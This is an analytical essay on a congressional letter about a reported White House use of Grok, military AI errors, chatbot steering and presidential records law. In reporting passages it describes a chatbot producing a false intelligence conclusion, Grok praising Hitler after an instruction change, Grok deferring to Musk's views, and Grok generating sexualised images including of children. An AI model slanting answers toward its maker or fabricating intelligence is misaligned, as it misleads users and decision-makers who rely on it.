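There was a practical case for asking for so little. The two lawmakers could not force the White House to hand over the logs, and demanding them would probably have started a fight over executive privilege, the doctrine that lets presidents keep some communications confidential. Preserving the logs requires no disclosure and keeps them available if someone later subpoenas them. But nobody outside the White House can check whether the logs are being preserved. Even a written list of the chatbot accounts in official use, without their contents, would have given Congress something to compare with later answers.

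### The dates of the letter and the deadline

News accounts give three different dates for the letter. The letter is dated Wednesday, October 28. Politico obtained it first and published its story early on Thursday, October 29, and Political Wire was quoting the story by 5:11 a.m. Washington time. The Oversight Democrats later issued a press release dated the same Thursday, and Wilkinson wrote that the lawmakers sent the letter that day. They may have finished it on Wednesday and held it overnight.

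Cortellessa and Nik Popli wrote in TIME that the letter was released on Friday, October 30. That looks like a mistake, because their article links to the copy on the Judiciary Democrats' website, and Wilkinson's story had linked to the same copy on Thursday afternoon.

The deadline was November 11, two weeks after the date of the letter and eight days after the midterm elections. It was also Veterans Day, a federal holiday, so the White House had until November 10 to hold the briefing on a working day. Wilkinson says that Raskin and Garcia chose the date to leave their committees time for "appropriate legislative and remedial actions".

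## The three reasons the lawmakers gave

Raskin and Garcia called the reported Oval Office session "deeply troubling" and gave three reasons. They wrote that Trump had turned to an error-prone technology instead of Congress before a military operation, that officials' use of unsecured chatbots endangers national security, and that a chatbot's designers can skew its answers to serve their own interests. They cited about nine examples, mostly from press reports, of which only three involve Grok.

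### War powers and the risk of error

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Trump ordered the attack on Venezuela without its authorisation. In the letter published by House Judiciary Democrats, the lawmakers linked this to the chatbot by complaining that Trump had consulted Grok and not them. The two complaints are independent. Congress would have had the same grievance if Trump had never used a chatbot, and asking an ambassador or a pollster the same question about Venezuelan opinion would not have given him authority to attack either. The constitutional point may be a good reason for hearings on Venezuela, but it is a weak reason for a briefing on chatbots.

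The claim that AI makes mistakes is more relevant. The lawmakers gave two military examples, both from articles published on September 18, 2026.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the military in the spring, during the war with Iran. The report alleged that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship and aircraft took off, according to the CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked into the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

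*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and returned a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report. The formatting may have done as much harm as the original error, because officers who would have questioned a pasted chatbot answer received what looked like any other report.

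The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered the problem. But according to CNN itself, the analyst wrote the report and other officials caught the mistake. Raskin and Garcia gave the same account as CNN.

The story rests on four unnamed sources. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war", but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command had no immediate comment for AFP, whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The lawmakers presented the episode as settled fact, but the sourcing is not strong enough for that.

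The lawmakers also wrote that the mistake was not isolated, and cited the Iranian school as proof. CNN's reporting would have supported this claim better. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. Nobody gave a number, so it's impossible to say how often such errors happen or whether analysts working without AI do any better.

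None of these accounts names the chatbot. It was probably not one on GenAI.mil, because it reportedly drew on classified material and that site is for unclassified work. Grok was also not on the site until the end of August. The chatbot could in theory have been Grok on a classified system, since Axios had reported in February on an agreement to allow that, but no one has reported that it was.

Even without Grok, the ship case is a useful comparison for the White House. Officials can check a claim about cargo, and people in the military did so before anyone boarded. If a president asks a chatbot a question in private, nobody else may ever see the answer. A forecast of how Venezuelans would react to an invasion is also much harder to check in advance than a cargo manifest. However, The Jerusalem Post also reports that officials who favour military AI argue that it speeds up decisions and that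 the United States must not fall behind China. Those arguments support using AI with checks, and the lawmakers did not ask Trump to stop using it.

### The school in Minab

The second example had far worse consequences but is weaker evidence about chatbots. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The lawmakers wrote that it killed at least 123 children. They quoted a Bloomberg investigation by Ben Bartenstein and Krishna Karra, which attributed the strike partly to the military's "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology".

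Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) similarly reports that Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. The Pentagon has not publicly endorsed that conclusion. It had not released its investigation by July, according to Outlook India's *US Strike On Iran School In Minab* (2026), or by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

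The problem seems to have started with an outdated intelligence file. The site had changed, but the military had not properly updated its file on it, according to Chennamkulath (2026) in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school, according to Livingstone (2026) in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The military also missed a note identifying one of the targets as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

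A planner using a paper map and the same outdated file could have made the same mistake, but the software made targeting faster. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reported that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The more targets software proposes, the more people the military needs to verify them.

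Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven AI project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder, he also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. If Shanahan is right, "overreliance" on AI is partly due to a shortage of targeting staff.

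The system, Maven, combines imagery and other intelligence to help officers find and choose targets. It is made by the software company Palantir and reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that the military used Anthropic's tools in the attack on Iran within hours of Trump announcing that the government would stop using them.

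Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Both companies have an interest in saying so. But Amodei's answer shows that a vendor may know little about how a military customer uses its model, and the same could be true of a vendor to the White House.

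Near the end of their reasons, Raskin and Garcia wrote that Americans have a right to know if the military killed schoolchildren on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot". Even as a conditional, this stretches the evidence. The reporting describes a targeting platform using old data, and none of it describes an officer asking a chatbot whether to strike the school. AFP, in The Korea Times, noted that neither the ship incident nor the school strike establishes a role for Grok. The Pentagon's AI chief reportedly swore that Grok had supported strikes in the same war, but nobody has linked that statement to Minab.

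A White House briefing would also be an odd place to investigate either case. Inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, would be better suited to it, and three Democratic senators had already asked for them to have unrestricted access to examine both incidents. Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons made the request to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The senators were also more careful than the House members, referring to "public reports" and a "potential" AI hallucination.

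### Signal, Polymarket and Musk's business in China

The lawmakers began their security argument with the administration's handling of sensitive information rather than with AI. They recalled that Hegseth had shared details of upcoming military strikes with his wife, brother and personal lawyer in a group chat on Signal, a private messaging app. The New York Times reported this in April 2025.

That episode is evidence that a senior official was willing to put sensitive information into an app outside the government's secure systems. It is only an analogy for chatbots, because the danger is different. Signal encrypts messages so that the company cannot read them, and Hegseth's problem was the people he included in the chat. A chatbot company's computers have to process the words of a prompt to answer it, so typing a secret into a chatbot shares it with an outside system even if the user tells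 no one else.

Garcia's own inquiry with Representative Suhas Subramanyam into unauthorised messaging platforms would have been a better example than Signal, because it concerns Trump himself and a message to one of his own officials on a commercial platform. The inquiry followed reports that a public post by Trump on Truth Social, addressed to Attorney General Pam Bondi, was supposed to have been a private message, according to the Office of Congressman Suhas Subramanyam's *Congressman Suhas Subramanyam and Ranking Member Robert Garcia Investigate* (2025). The lawmakers did not use this example in their security argument.

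Polymarket is a prediction market where people can bet on future events, including military invasions. Raskin and Garcia wrote that a US soldier had used classified information to place large bets on Maduro's removal, possibly compromising the mission. The April 2026 Justice Department press release cited in their footnote announced charges against the soldier, not a conviction.

The lawmakers' account of the Polymarket case does not involve a chatbot. The allegation is that someone who already had access to secrets misused them, and better chatbot security would not have stopped him. But the case illustrates that advance knowledge of the operation was worth money. Anyone at a chatbot company who saw a president ask about capturing Maduro, and recognised who was asking, could have placed the same kind of bet, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

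Musk's business in China is the only one of these examples that involves the owner of Grok. The lawmakers called China one of Maduro's closest allies and cited a Newsweek article on Tesla, Musk's car company. Tesla took in $4.7 billion from China between April and June 2026, about 17 percent of its revenue for the quarter, and China accounted for more than half of its deliveries the year before. This gives Musk a reason to want good relations with Beijing, but it does not show that he leaked anything, and the lawmakers did not allege that he had.

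The China example also fits the December session badly, because Musk was reportedly in the room. If Trump asked about capturing Maduro while Musk was there, Musk could have learned of the idea by listening, however secure the chatbot was. His Chinese interests matter more for conversations he was not part of, where he could learn what Trump had asked only through his company.

The lawmakers described the President's chatbot use as "unsecured", but they did not know whether it was. That depends on the device, the account and the version of Grok, none of which TIME reported. Their case would have been stronger if they had cited the National Security Agency's reported findings about Grok, which Senator Warren had raised in March. Those findings also rest on anonymous sources, but they are about the security of the chatbot Trump was said to be using.

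### How a maker can steer a chatbot

The last argument is about manipulation. Raskin and Garcia warned of "malign influence from unknown and unaccountable third parties", although their main examples involve Musk, who is well known. They are right that a company can change its chatbot's answers for every user. It has two main ways to do so.

The quicker way is to edit the system prompt, the written instructions that the company puts before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The model generates its reply from both these instructions and the user's words. If the company adds an instruction to distrust news organisations, the chatbot may answer thousands of questions differently from the next message on, and a user who asks only one of them has no way to notice. The company can remove the instruction just as quickly.

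The slower way is further training. The company gives the model examples of answers it likes, or scores the model's own answers, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. This can shift replies on subjects that none of the examples covered. It is also harder to detect and undo, because there is no written instruction to find and delete. A government customer that writes its own system prompt would still get the slant from training.

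All chatbot makers use both methods, mostly for ordinary purposes such as making a chatbot polite or stopping it from helping with crimes. The administration itself accepts that makers can slant a model, since Trump's executive order requires agencies to buy AI that is truth-seeking and neutral.

In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X. The lawmakers blamed Musk, who had wanted less "politically correct" answers and had promised to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". They quoted a Grok post that attributed the change to "Elon's recent tweaks". That post is weak evidence, because a chatbot generates explanations of its behaviour in the same way as any other text, usually without access to a record of what its developers changed.

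The company's own statements are better evidence. Musk at first largely blamed users, saying that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", according to Axios' *Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language*. A post from Grok's account said that xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. On July 12 xAI apologised and gave a fuller account. It said that a change to the code behind the Grok account on X had given the chatbot new instructions for about 16 hours: to be blunt, not to worry about offending the politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. When users posted extremist material, Grok followed their lead. xAI said it had removed the code and published the new system prompt.

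xAI admitted that a few lines of its instructions had changed Grok's public behaviour within hours, but said the underlying model was not the cause. If that is right, a separate version of Grok with different instructions might have worked normally that day, so the incident does not prove that the product sold to agencies would have failed in the same way. The Jewish House Democrats who wrote to Hegseth that month raised the concern that Musk could directly alter the answers of "Grok for Government". Axios reported that the 16 members of Congress who wrote to Musk about the posts included Senator James Lankford and Representative Chris Smith, both Republicans.

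A president's staff would have more trouble noticing a small, steady political tilt in a chatbot's answers than praise for Hitler. *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (New York Times, 2025) compared Grok's answers to 41 political questions under successive versions of xAI's instructions. By July 11, 2025, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The instructions clearly changed Grok's answers, but xAI could not move all of them in the direction Musk wanted.

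Grok has also deferred to Musk without being instructed to. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Its displayed steps showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own, so it had looked for what the company or Musk might think. The company changed the system prompt to tell Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of xAI or Musk. In November, weeks before the reported Oval Office session, Grok was telling users that Musk was fitter than the basketball star LeBron James, which Musk blamed on hostile prompting.

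These findings are about 2025 versions of Grok. xAI has changed its models and instructions since then, so the findings don't establish how Grok was answering political questions when the lawmakers wrote in October 2026. They also don't show that anyone had tampered with the answer about Maduro. Somebody would have to put the same questions repeatedly to the version the White House uses, and compare the answers with those of other chatbots, to find a slant in the current product.

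The lawmakers' other main example was sexualised images. They cited a report that Musk had directed Grok's engineers to embrace sexualised material, and wrote that Grok had produced millions of sexualised images over 11 days, including an estimated 23,000 depicting children. They also cited the case of a Wyoming man who used Grok to make thousands of explicit images of his 11-year-old stepdaughter. In January 2026, after an international outcry, X said it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

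The images are terrible, and they are good evidence that xAI released a product without adequate safeguards. They are much weaker evidence that Musk can steer a president, because Grok produced them at users' request, while the lawmakers were warning about a company secretly shaping an answer that the user thinks is neutral. The images do raise doubts about xAI's judgement, which a government buyer might reasonably want to consider before relying on its other products.

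### The case for a briefing without the Venezuela report

If the official who spoke to TIME was wrong and Trump never asked Grok about Maduro, the complaint that he consulted the chatbot instead of Congress has no basis. The Signal and Polymarket examples would add little support, since neither involved a chatbot.

The ship would still be a good reason to ask how White House staff check chatbots' answers, if they use chatbots for official work. Nobody outside the White House seems to know whether they do, but lawmakers could at least find out from a briefing. Lawmakers also do not need proof of a leak to ask about security, including which products officials use and what they may type into them.

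The argument about the chatbots' makers is the strongest, because xAI has acknowledged that its instructions changed Grok's answers and because it sells Grok to the government. The argument also applies to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, though their makers have given less cause for alarm. But the lawmakers asked mainly about possible leaks from the President's conversations and very little about companies influencing the answers. None of the briefing topics that reporters listed directly covers who can change a chatbot's instructions, or whether the White House would learn of a change.

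## Whether White House prompts must be preserved

Raskin and Garcia based only one part of their letter on a statute, the demand to preserve prompts and outputs. Until the 1970s, presidents owned their papers. After resigning over Watergate, Richard Nixon arranged to take more than 40 million pages and his Oval Office tapes to California, under an agreement that allowed the tapes to be destroyed eventually. Congress acted to take the material back, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026), and in 1978 it passed the Presidential Records Act to cover future presidents.

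### What counts as a presidential record

The Act is part of Title 44 of the U.S. Code. A presidential record has to meet three conditions, all in section 2201:

- It is "documentary material", which includes letters, pictures and electronic recordings in any form.
- The President, the President's immediate staff, or a person or unit in the Executive Office that advises or assists the President created or received it.
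- They did so in the course of activities that "relate to or have an effect upon" the President's official or ceremonial duties.

A saved chat easily meets the first condition, but a spoken exchange that nobody saved may leave no material to preserve. Section 2203 separately requires the President to make sure that his official "activities, deliberations, decisions, and policies" are adequately documented. A president who discussed a policy with a chatbot that kept no log might therefore need to have someone write a note of the conversation, although he has wide discretion over how to document his work.

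The Presidential Records Act does not cover the official records of agencies. Some bodies in the Executive Office, such as OMB, count as agencies and follow a different law. The letter refers broadly to "advisors in the Executive Office", so it probably includes a few prompts that the Act does not cover.

The Act also excludes personal records, which are purely private materials that neither relate to nor affect the President's duties, such as diaries that nobody uses for government business.

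Under section 2202, the United States has "complete ownership, possession, and control" of presidential records. The lawmakers' description of official prompts and outputs as "the sole property of the United States" is a fair paraphrase of this. They went slightly too far in writing that these "legally must be preserved for posterity", because section 2203 lets a president dispose of records that no longer have "administrative, historical, informational, or evidentiary value". He has to follow a procedure first:

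1. He gets the written views of the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives.
2. If the Archivist does not intend to consult Congress, he can go ahead.
3. If the Archivist thinks the records may be of special interest to Congress, or that consulting it is in the public interest, the Archivist asks two committees in each chamber for advice.
4. The committees must then have the disposal schedule for at least 60 days before he acts. Longer recesses do not count towards the 60 days.

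Neither the Archivist nor the committees can veto the disposal, but the wait gives Congress time to pass a law against it. After the October 28 letter, an Archivist would struggle to argue that a log of the Grok session was of no special interest to Congress. But if someone deletes a chat by hand, or an app deletes it automatically, the procedure never takes place.

### Four prompts

The lawmakers' case for preservation would be strongest if Trump typed a **policy question** into ChatGPT on a White House laptop, such as how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture. He would have created the prompt and received the output, and both would relate to his duties as commander-in-chief. It would make no difference whether he wanted advice or only a prediction, or whether he acted on the answer.

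The White House could reply that Trump was thinking aloud in private, as if in a diary. That would be hard to defend for a question about a military operation that he ordered weeks later. It is more plausible for the reported questions about his presidency and legacy, such as "How will historians rank me?" The definition of a presidential record covers any "reasonably segregable portion" of a document, so the White House could separate the personal parts of a log but could not discard the questions about Maduro with them.

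The second case is a **draft speech**. A White House speechwriter asks Gemini for a state dinner toast, dislikes the result and closes the window. The speechwriter is on the President's staff and the toast is for a ceremonial duty, so the prompt and the draft both seem to be records. Congress exempted extra copies that someone keeps only for reference and clearly labels as copies, but it did not exempt rejected drafts.

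A 2026 court ruling on text messages suggests that the proper way to discard a worthless draft, such as a rejected toast, is to ask the Archivist. The administration had complained in that case about having to keep trivial texts, calling it a "senseless and indiscriminate retention mandate". In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge John Bates accepted that some texts probably contain nothing meaningful, but answered that this did not allow the White House to override Congress's decision.

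If Trump asked a chatbot which House candidates to campaign for before the midterms, the exchange would probably be a personal record. Congress excluded material about particular people's elections from presidential records unless it relates to or directly affects the President's duties. A question about whether capturing Maduro would help Republicans in Florida would probably be a presidential record, since it is also about a military operation.

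The hardest case is a question sent to Grok through Musk's own account, which may have happened in December. The definition of a presidential record does not depend on who owns the device or account. If Trump typed the prompt on Musk's phone, Trump created it, and the United States has a good claim to own it.

If Trump spoke and Musk typed, the claim is weaker, because Musk was no longer on the staff and only Grok's answer could count. It would count only if Trump "received" it by reading it on Musk's screen or hearing it aloud, and the Act doesn't define "received". If a visitor shows the President a letter and then puts it back in his pocket, it would be odd to say the letter now belongs to the government. But if nothing on a visitor's phone ever counted, using one would be an easy way around the Act. The duty to document deliberations doesn't depend on who held the phone, so it may be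 the better argument for requiring at least a note of the session.

Ownership of the log would also not give the White House possession of it, because the Act's duties during a presidency fall on the President, his staff and the Archivist, not on Musk or xAI.

### The twenty-day rule for unofficial accounts

Congress added section 2209 in 2014 to deal with officials who did government business from private email. The section bars the President and his staff from creating or sending a presidential record from an unofficial messaging account unless they copy it to an official account at the time or forward a complete copy within 20 days.

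This rule probably doesn't cover a prompt typed into Grok's own app, even on a personal account. It applies to "electronic messages", which the U.S. Code defines as email and other systems that people use for "communicating between individuals", and a chatbot is not an individual in the ordinary sense. The prompt can still be a presidential record under the general definition.

A lawyer could argue that the rule applies if Trump used Grok inside X. People can message each other from an X account, and a messaging account is "any account that sends electronic messages". On this argument, a president who creates a record with such an account has to copy it, even if the record is a conversation with software. No court appears to have considered the argument, and it may be strained.

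If the rule did apply, a copy of a December session should have been in an official account by January 20, 2026 at the latest, more than nine months before the letter. The section provides for workplace discipline of staff who intentionally break the rule, but it has no penalty for a president.

### The different rule for federal agencies

On August 21, 2026, the National Archives sent agency records officers a memorandum on how to handle chatbot records. Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, noted that the memorandum addressed only the Federal Records Act, a 1950 law that covers agencies such as the Pentagon and the Treasury but not the President.

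The definition of a federal record, unlike that of a presidential record, requires that the agency has preserved the material or that the material is "appropriate for preservation" because of the evidence or information it contains. This is why the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* could tell agencies that using AI does not in itself create a record. Whether the material is a record depends on what agencies do with it, including whether they rely on it in making decisions, circulate it or save it in their own systems.

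The Archives gave the example of an employee who asks an AI system early research questions for a white paper. She leaves its logging feature on in case she wants to look back, then changes her topic and never uses or shares the answers. Her prompts and the outputs are probably not records. If a presidential aide did the same research for the President, the prompts and outputs probably would be records, because the definition of presidential records covers what the aide created, whether or not the White House found it useful.

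| Material | At an agency | In the White House |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt about official business, never used or shared | Probably not a record | Probably a record |
| Output saved and used in official business | Probably a record | Probably a record |
| Output that stays on a vendor's servers | Not necessarily "received" by the agency | Unclear if nobody in the White House typed the prompt |
| Uncirculated preliminary draft | Often not a record | Probably a record |

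Even when an agency's chat is a record, the agency may not have to keep it for long. If the agency needs a record for less than 180 days, it can destroy the record when that need ends. It can also destroy a record used only to produce a later one, once the later one exists. The National Archives has approved these disposals in general schedules. A president, by contrast, must get the Archivist's views before destroying records.

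The Archives' guidance on when an agency has "received" information is for a different law, but White House lawyers might borrow its reasoning. The Archives wrote that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude can passively hold AI-generated information without an agency having received it, unless someone downloads the information or otherwise captures it for official use. On that reading, the White House might never have legally received Grok's answer to Trump. The reading would not exclude a prompt that Trump himself had created, though, and it would help the lawyers less if he relied on the answer, since reliance in decision-making is one of the Archives' main signs of a record.

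### Who can enforce the Act against a sitting President

The Presidential Records Act is hard to enforce against a sitting president. He remains "exclusively responsible" for his records until he leaves office, and the Archivist cannot disclose them without his direction. The Federal Records Act lets the Archivist ask the Attorney General to act when someone unlawfully removes agency records, but Judge Bates pointed out that Congress put no equivalent provision in the Presidential Records Act.

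Private groups have sued to try to fill the gap. In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that courts cannot review how a president manages records that everyone agrees are presidential. It reasoned that Congress had deliberately given presidents nearly complete control of these records during their terms, and that judges would upset the balance Congress had struck if they supervised presidents' decisions.

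Two years later, in *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President*, the same court allowed one kind of judicial review, that of guidelines on what is and is not a presidential record. Without it, a White House could label agency records "presidential" and keep them from the public for years.

Under these two decisions, someone could probably challenge in court a written White House policy that prompts are never presidential records, but a court would probably refuse to hear a case if the White House accepted that prompts are records and then failed to save one of the President's chats.

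During Trump's first term, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) sued over reports that White House staff used apps that automatically erased messages. The D.C. Circuit ruled against CREW in 2019 and warned courts against "micromanaging" the President's daily operations. CREW lost another Presidential Records Act case in 2020, partly because the judge concluded that courts lack authority to order the President to comply.

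A 2025 suit over the Signal messages of Hegseth and other officials relied on the Federal Records Act instead, so it is not much of a guide to how a court would treat a president's chats with Grok.

### The Justice Department's attack on the Act

In 2026 the administration went much further than earlier presidents by disputing the Act itself. On April 1, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the President's counsel in *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) that the Act was unconstitutional and that Trump no longer had to comply with it.

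The Office first argued that Congress has no power to pass such a law. Presidents owned their papers for almost two centuries without interference from Congress, and the Office took this as a sign that Congress could not interfere. It also rejected each source of power it considered, arguing that Congress had no valid legislative need for the records, that Congress's power over agencies does not extend to the President's own office, and that Congress cannot use its spending power to regulate another branch.

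Second, the Office argued that the Act strengthens Congress at the expense of an independent presidency. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), however, the Supreme Court had upheld the law that took Nixon's records. The Office argued that Congress had written that law for one president's papers in extraordinary circumstances, whereas the 1978 Act applies permanently to every president. It also argued that the Court had decided the case wrongly. It concluded that the faults affected the whole Act, so no part of it was valid.

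The history supports the Office's position. A court later held that Nixon owned his papers when Congress took them, and the government settled with his estate for $18 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. But private ownership before 1978 does not prove that Congress lacked the power to change the rule for future presidents.

The Research Service, which advises Congress, found other problems with the opinion. The Office had not addressed the Constitution's Property Clause, which lets Congress make rules for property belonging to the United States and may be the best basis for the Act. The Act also gives Congress no right to see a sitting president's records, so it is hard to call it a law for congressional access. Congress also included a clause that keeps the rest of the Act in force if a court strikes down one provision.

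The Office of Legal Counsel had earlier taken a different view, telling Congress in 1978 that the bill raised "no substantial separation of powers problems". In the last days of Trump's first term, its *Responsibility for Electronic Presidential Records on Hardware of the Executive Office* (January 2021) applied the Act to electronic records that a departing president leaves on White House equipment.

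Other legal commentators were surprised by the reversal. Christopher Fonzone wrote in Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* (2026) that essentially no commentary had questioned the Act's constitutionality. Shaub called the opinion "shocking" in *A New Low?* (2026). In a May 4 letter on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's website (2026), lawmakers objected that it is for the courts to decide what the law is.

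### What changed inside the White House

The day after the opinion, White House Counsel David Warrington sent staff new instructions that were stricter than the opinion might suggest. Staff should preserve any material related to their duties, whatever its medium, and could not permanently delete emails or files saved on White House computers. The preservation rule would seem to cover chatbot logs, although Bates mentions no specific rule for chatbots in his summary of the memo.

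The instructions on text messages were looser. Staff had to keep a text only if it was the sole record of a decision or government action, or contained unique information. Warrington encouraged them to put such information into an email or memo. Bates noticed that this could leave almost no texts to preserve, because a text was no longer unique once someone had copied its information. A similar rule for chatbots would let an aide replace an exchange with a summary, losing the exact wording of the prompts and outputs.

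More important for the Grok session, the memo was addressed only to staff. At a hearing in May, government lawyers conceded that the new instructions did not cover records Trump created on a personal device and that White House systems would not save those records automatically, even though they would typically have historical value. The lawyers also could not promise that Trump would notify the Archivist before destroying records. The White House's technology director had assured the court that a database archived texts from work phones, but he did not mention personal phones.

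The chat session took place in December, about four months before the April opinion. The administration had not yet adopted the view that the Act was invalid, so it cannot easily use the opinion to explain a failure to save the chat at the time. The opinion matters more if a log survived until April and someone has deleted it since.

### The lawsuits and Judge Bates's order

The American Historical Association, whose members use presidential records in their research, and the watchdog group American Oversight sued within a week of the opinion. CREW and the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) sued on April 24. They alleged that Trump and his counsel had decided that the Act was unconstitutional before asking the Justice Department for its opinion.

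Bates ruled for the groups on May 20. He first had to address *Armstrong v. Bush*, a 1991 decision that protects a president's choices under the Act from judicial review. Bates held that this protection did not apply because the White House claimed to be acting under the President's own constitutional powers. The groups would have had a harder case if the White House had accepted the Act and argued only about how to carry it out.

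Bates found the Act likely constitutional. He relied mainly on the Property Clause and rejected the government's suggestion that the framers could not have had presidential papers in mind. Relying on the clause is somewhat circular, since presidential records are federal property only because Congress declared them so. Bates answered that Congress may decide who will own records that do not yet exist, and then regulate them. He found a second basis in Congress's power to make laws "necessary and proper" for running the government.

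The administration argued that advisers would be less candid if they knew the public would eventually read their advice. This is a reasonable worry, and it might apply to a president who uses a chatbot to test ideas he would not share with his staff. But the public generally cannot request records until five years after a president leaves office, which for Trump would be January 2034. He can restrict some categories, including national defence and confidential advice, for up to twelve years, and can still claim privilege afterwards. Bates also noted that the government had produced no evidence of what it costs to comply.

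The judge ordered White House staff to follow the Act and not to rely on the Justice Department's opinion or Warrington's memo. CBS News reported that the order took effect on May 26 and covers Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, her deputy Stephen Miller and employees throughout the Executive Office, but not Trump or Vice President JD Vance. Roll Call's *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act* (2026) noted that the Act's requirements extend to personal devices.

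This means an aide who uses Grok on a private phone for official work has to preserve the exchange. An aide also has to preserve any chat that Trump forwards to them, but the order does not cover a chat that Trump keeps on his own phone. An official who only watched him use Grok, as TIME's source apparently did, might have nothing to preserve.

The historians had also wanted Trump's aides to tell the court whenever they knew he had destroyed records. Bates refused, calling the request unworkable and too intrusive. The order therefore gives nobody outside the White House a way to find out if Trump deletes a chat.

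### The appeal

Bates's ruling is preliminary. He decided only that the groups were likely to win, and the administration appealed. It also asked to pause the case in his court during the appeal, according to the filings listed in American Oversight's *American Historical Association et al., v. Trump et al* (2026).

On August 19, the American Historical Association (2026) and the other groups asked the D.C. Circuit to uphold the order. Lawmakers, national security veterans and former archivists filed briefs supporting them, as the association announced in *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former US Archivists Urge Appeals Court*. The former archivists, who filed *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Peterson, Carlin and colleagues, 2026), included David Ferriero and Colleen Shogan, who had both led the National Archives.

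The appeals judges heard the case on October 16, twelve days before Raskin and Garcia wrote their letter. They pressed the government's lawyer to say where a president's authority over his own work documents would end, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. Tough questions suggest some scepticism but do not reliably predict a ruling, and the court does not appear to have issued one by early December. *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the case could go to the Supreme Court after a ruling.

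The appeal could decide whether the lawmakers' demand has any legal force. If the administration wins on the constitutional question, the White House would have no duty under the Act to keep a Grok log, and the log might be Trump's private property. The White House's assurance that it keeps all the records the law requires would then guarantee very little. If the administration loses, staff would still have to preserve their official prompts, but the order on appeal does not bind Trump himself.

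## Who can read a prompt sent from the White House

The company that runs a chatbot usually has its own copy of each prompt and output, regardless of what the White House saves. Who can open that copy depends on the device, the account and the contract. In December 2025, for example, Trump reportedly asked a chatbot how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. The question quoted no secret information, but many people would still have wanted to read it.

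### From the phone to the deleted log

Suppose Trump enters the question in a chatbot app on a phone:

1. The phone holds the words in readable form. Anyone who can see the screen can read them, and so can spyware on the phone. If Trump dictates the question, everyone in the room hears it.
2. The app encrypts the prompt and sends it over a mobile or office network. The network's operator can normally see which service the phone contacted, when, and roughly how much data it sent, but not the words. An office can see more on devices it manages, if it has installed software that inspects encrypted traffic.
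3. The vendor's servers decrypt the prompt. Some vendors rent servers from a cloud company, whose employees maintain the machines.
4. The model processes the prompt and writes an output. Grok can also search the web and public posts on X while it answers, according to a list of consumer questions and answers from xAI (2025). A search may pass words from the prompt to other services.
5. The vendor stores the exchange in the account's history. Anyone who can sign in to the account can read it, and some of the vendor's engineers may have access to the database.
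6. Automated filters check the exchange for misuse and may send it to an employee or contractor to review.
7. The vendor may use the exchange to train later models. People sometimes read and rate training material, and models occasionally repeat distinctive passages from it.
8. The user deletes the chat, and it disappears from his screen. The vendor's copies can last for weeks, or much longer if the law requires.

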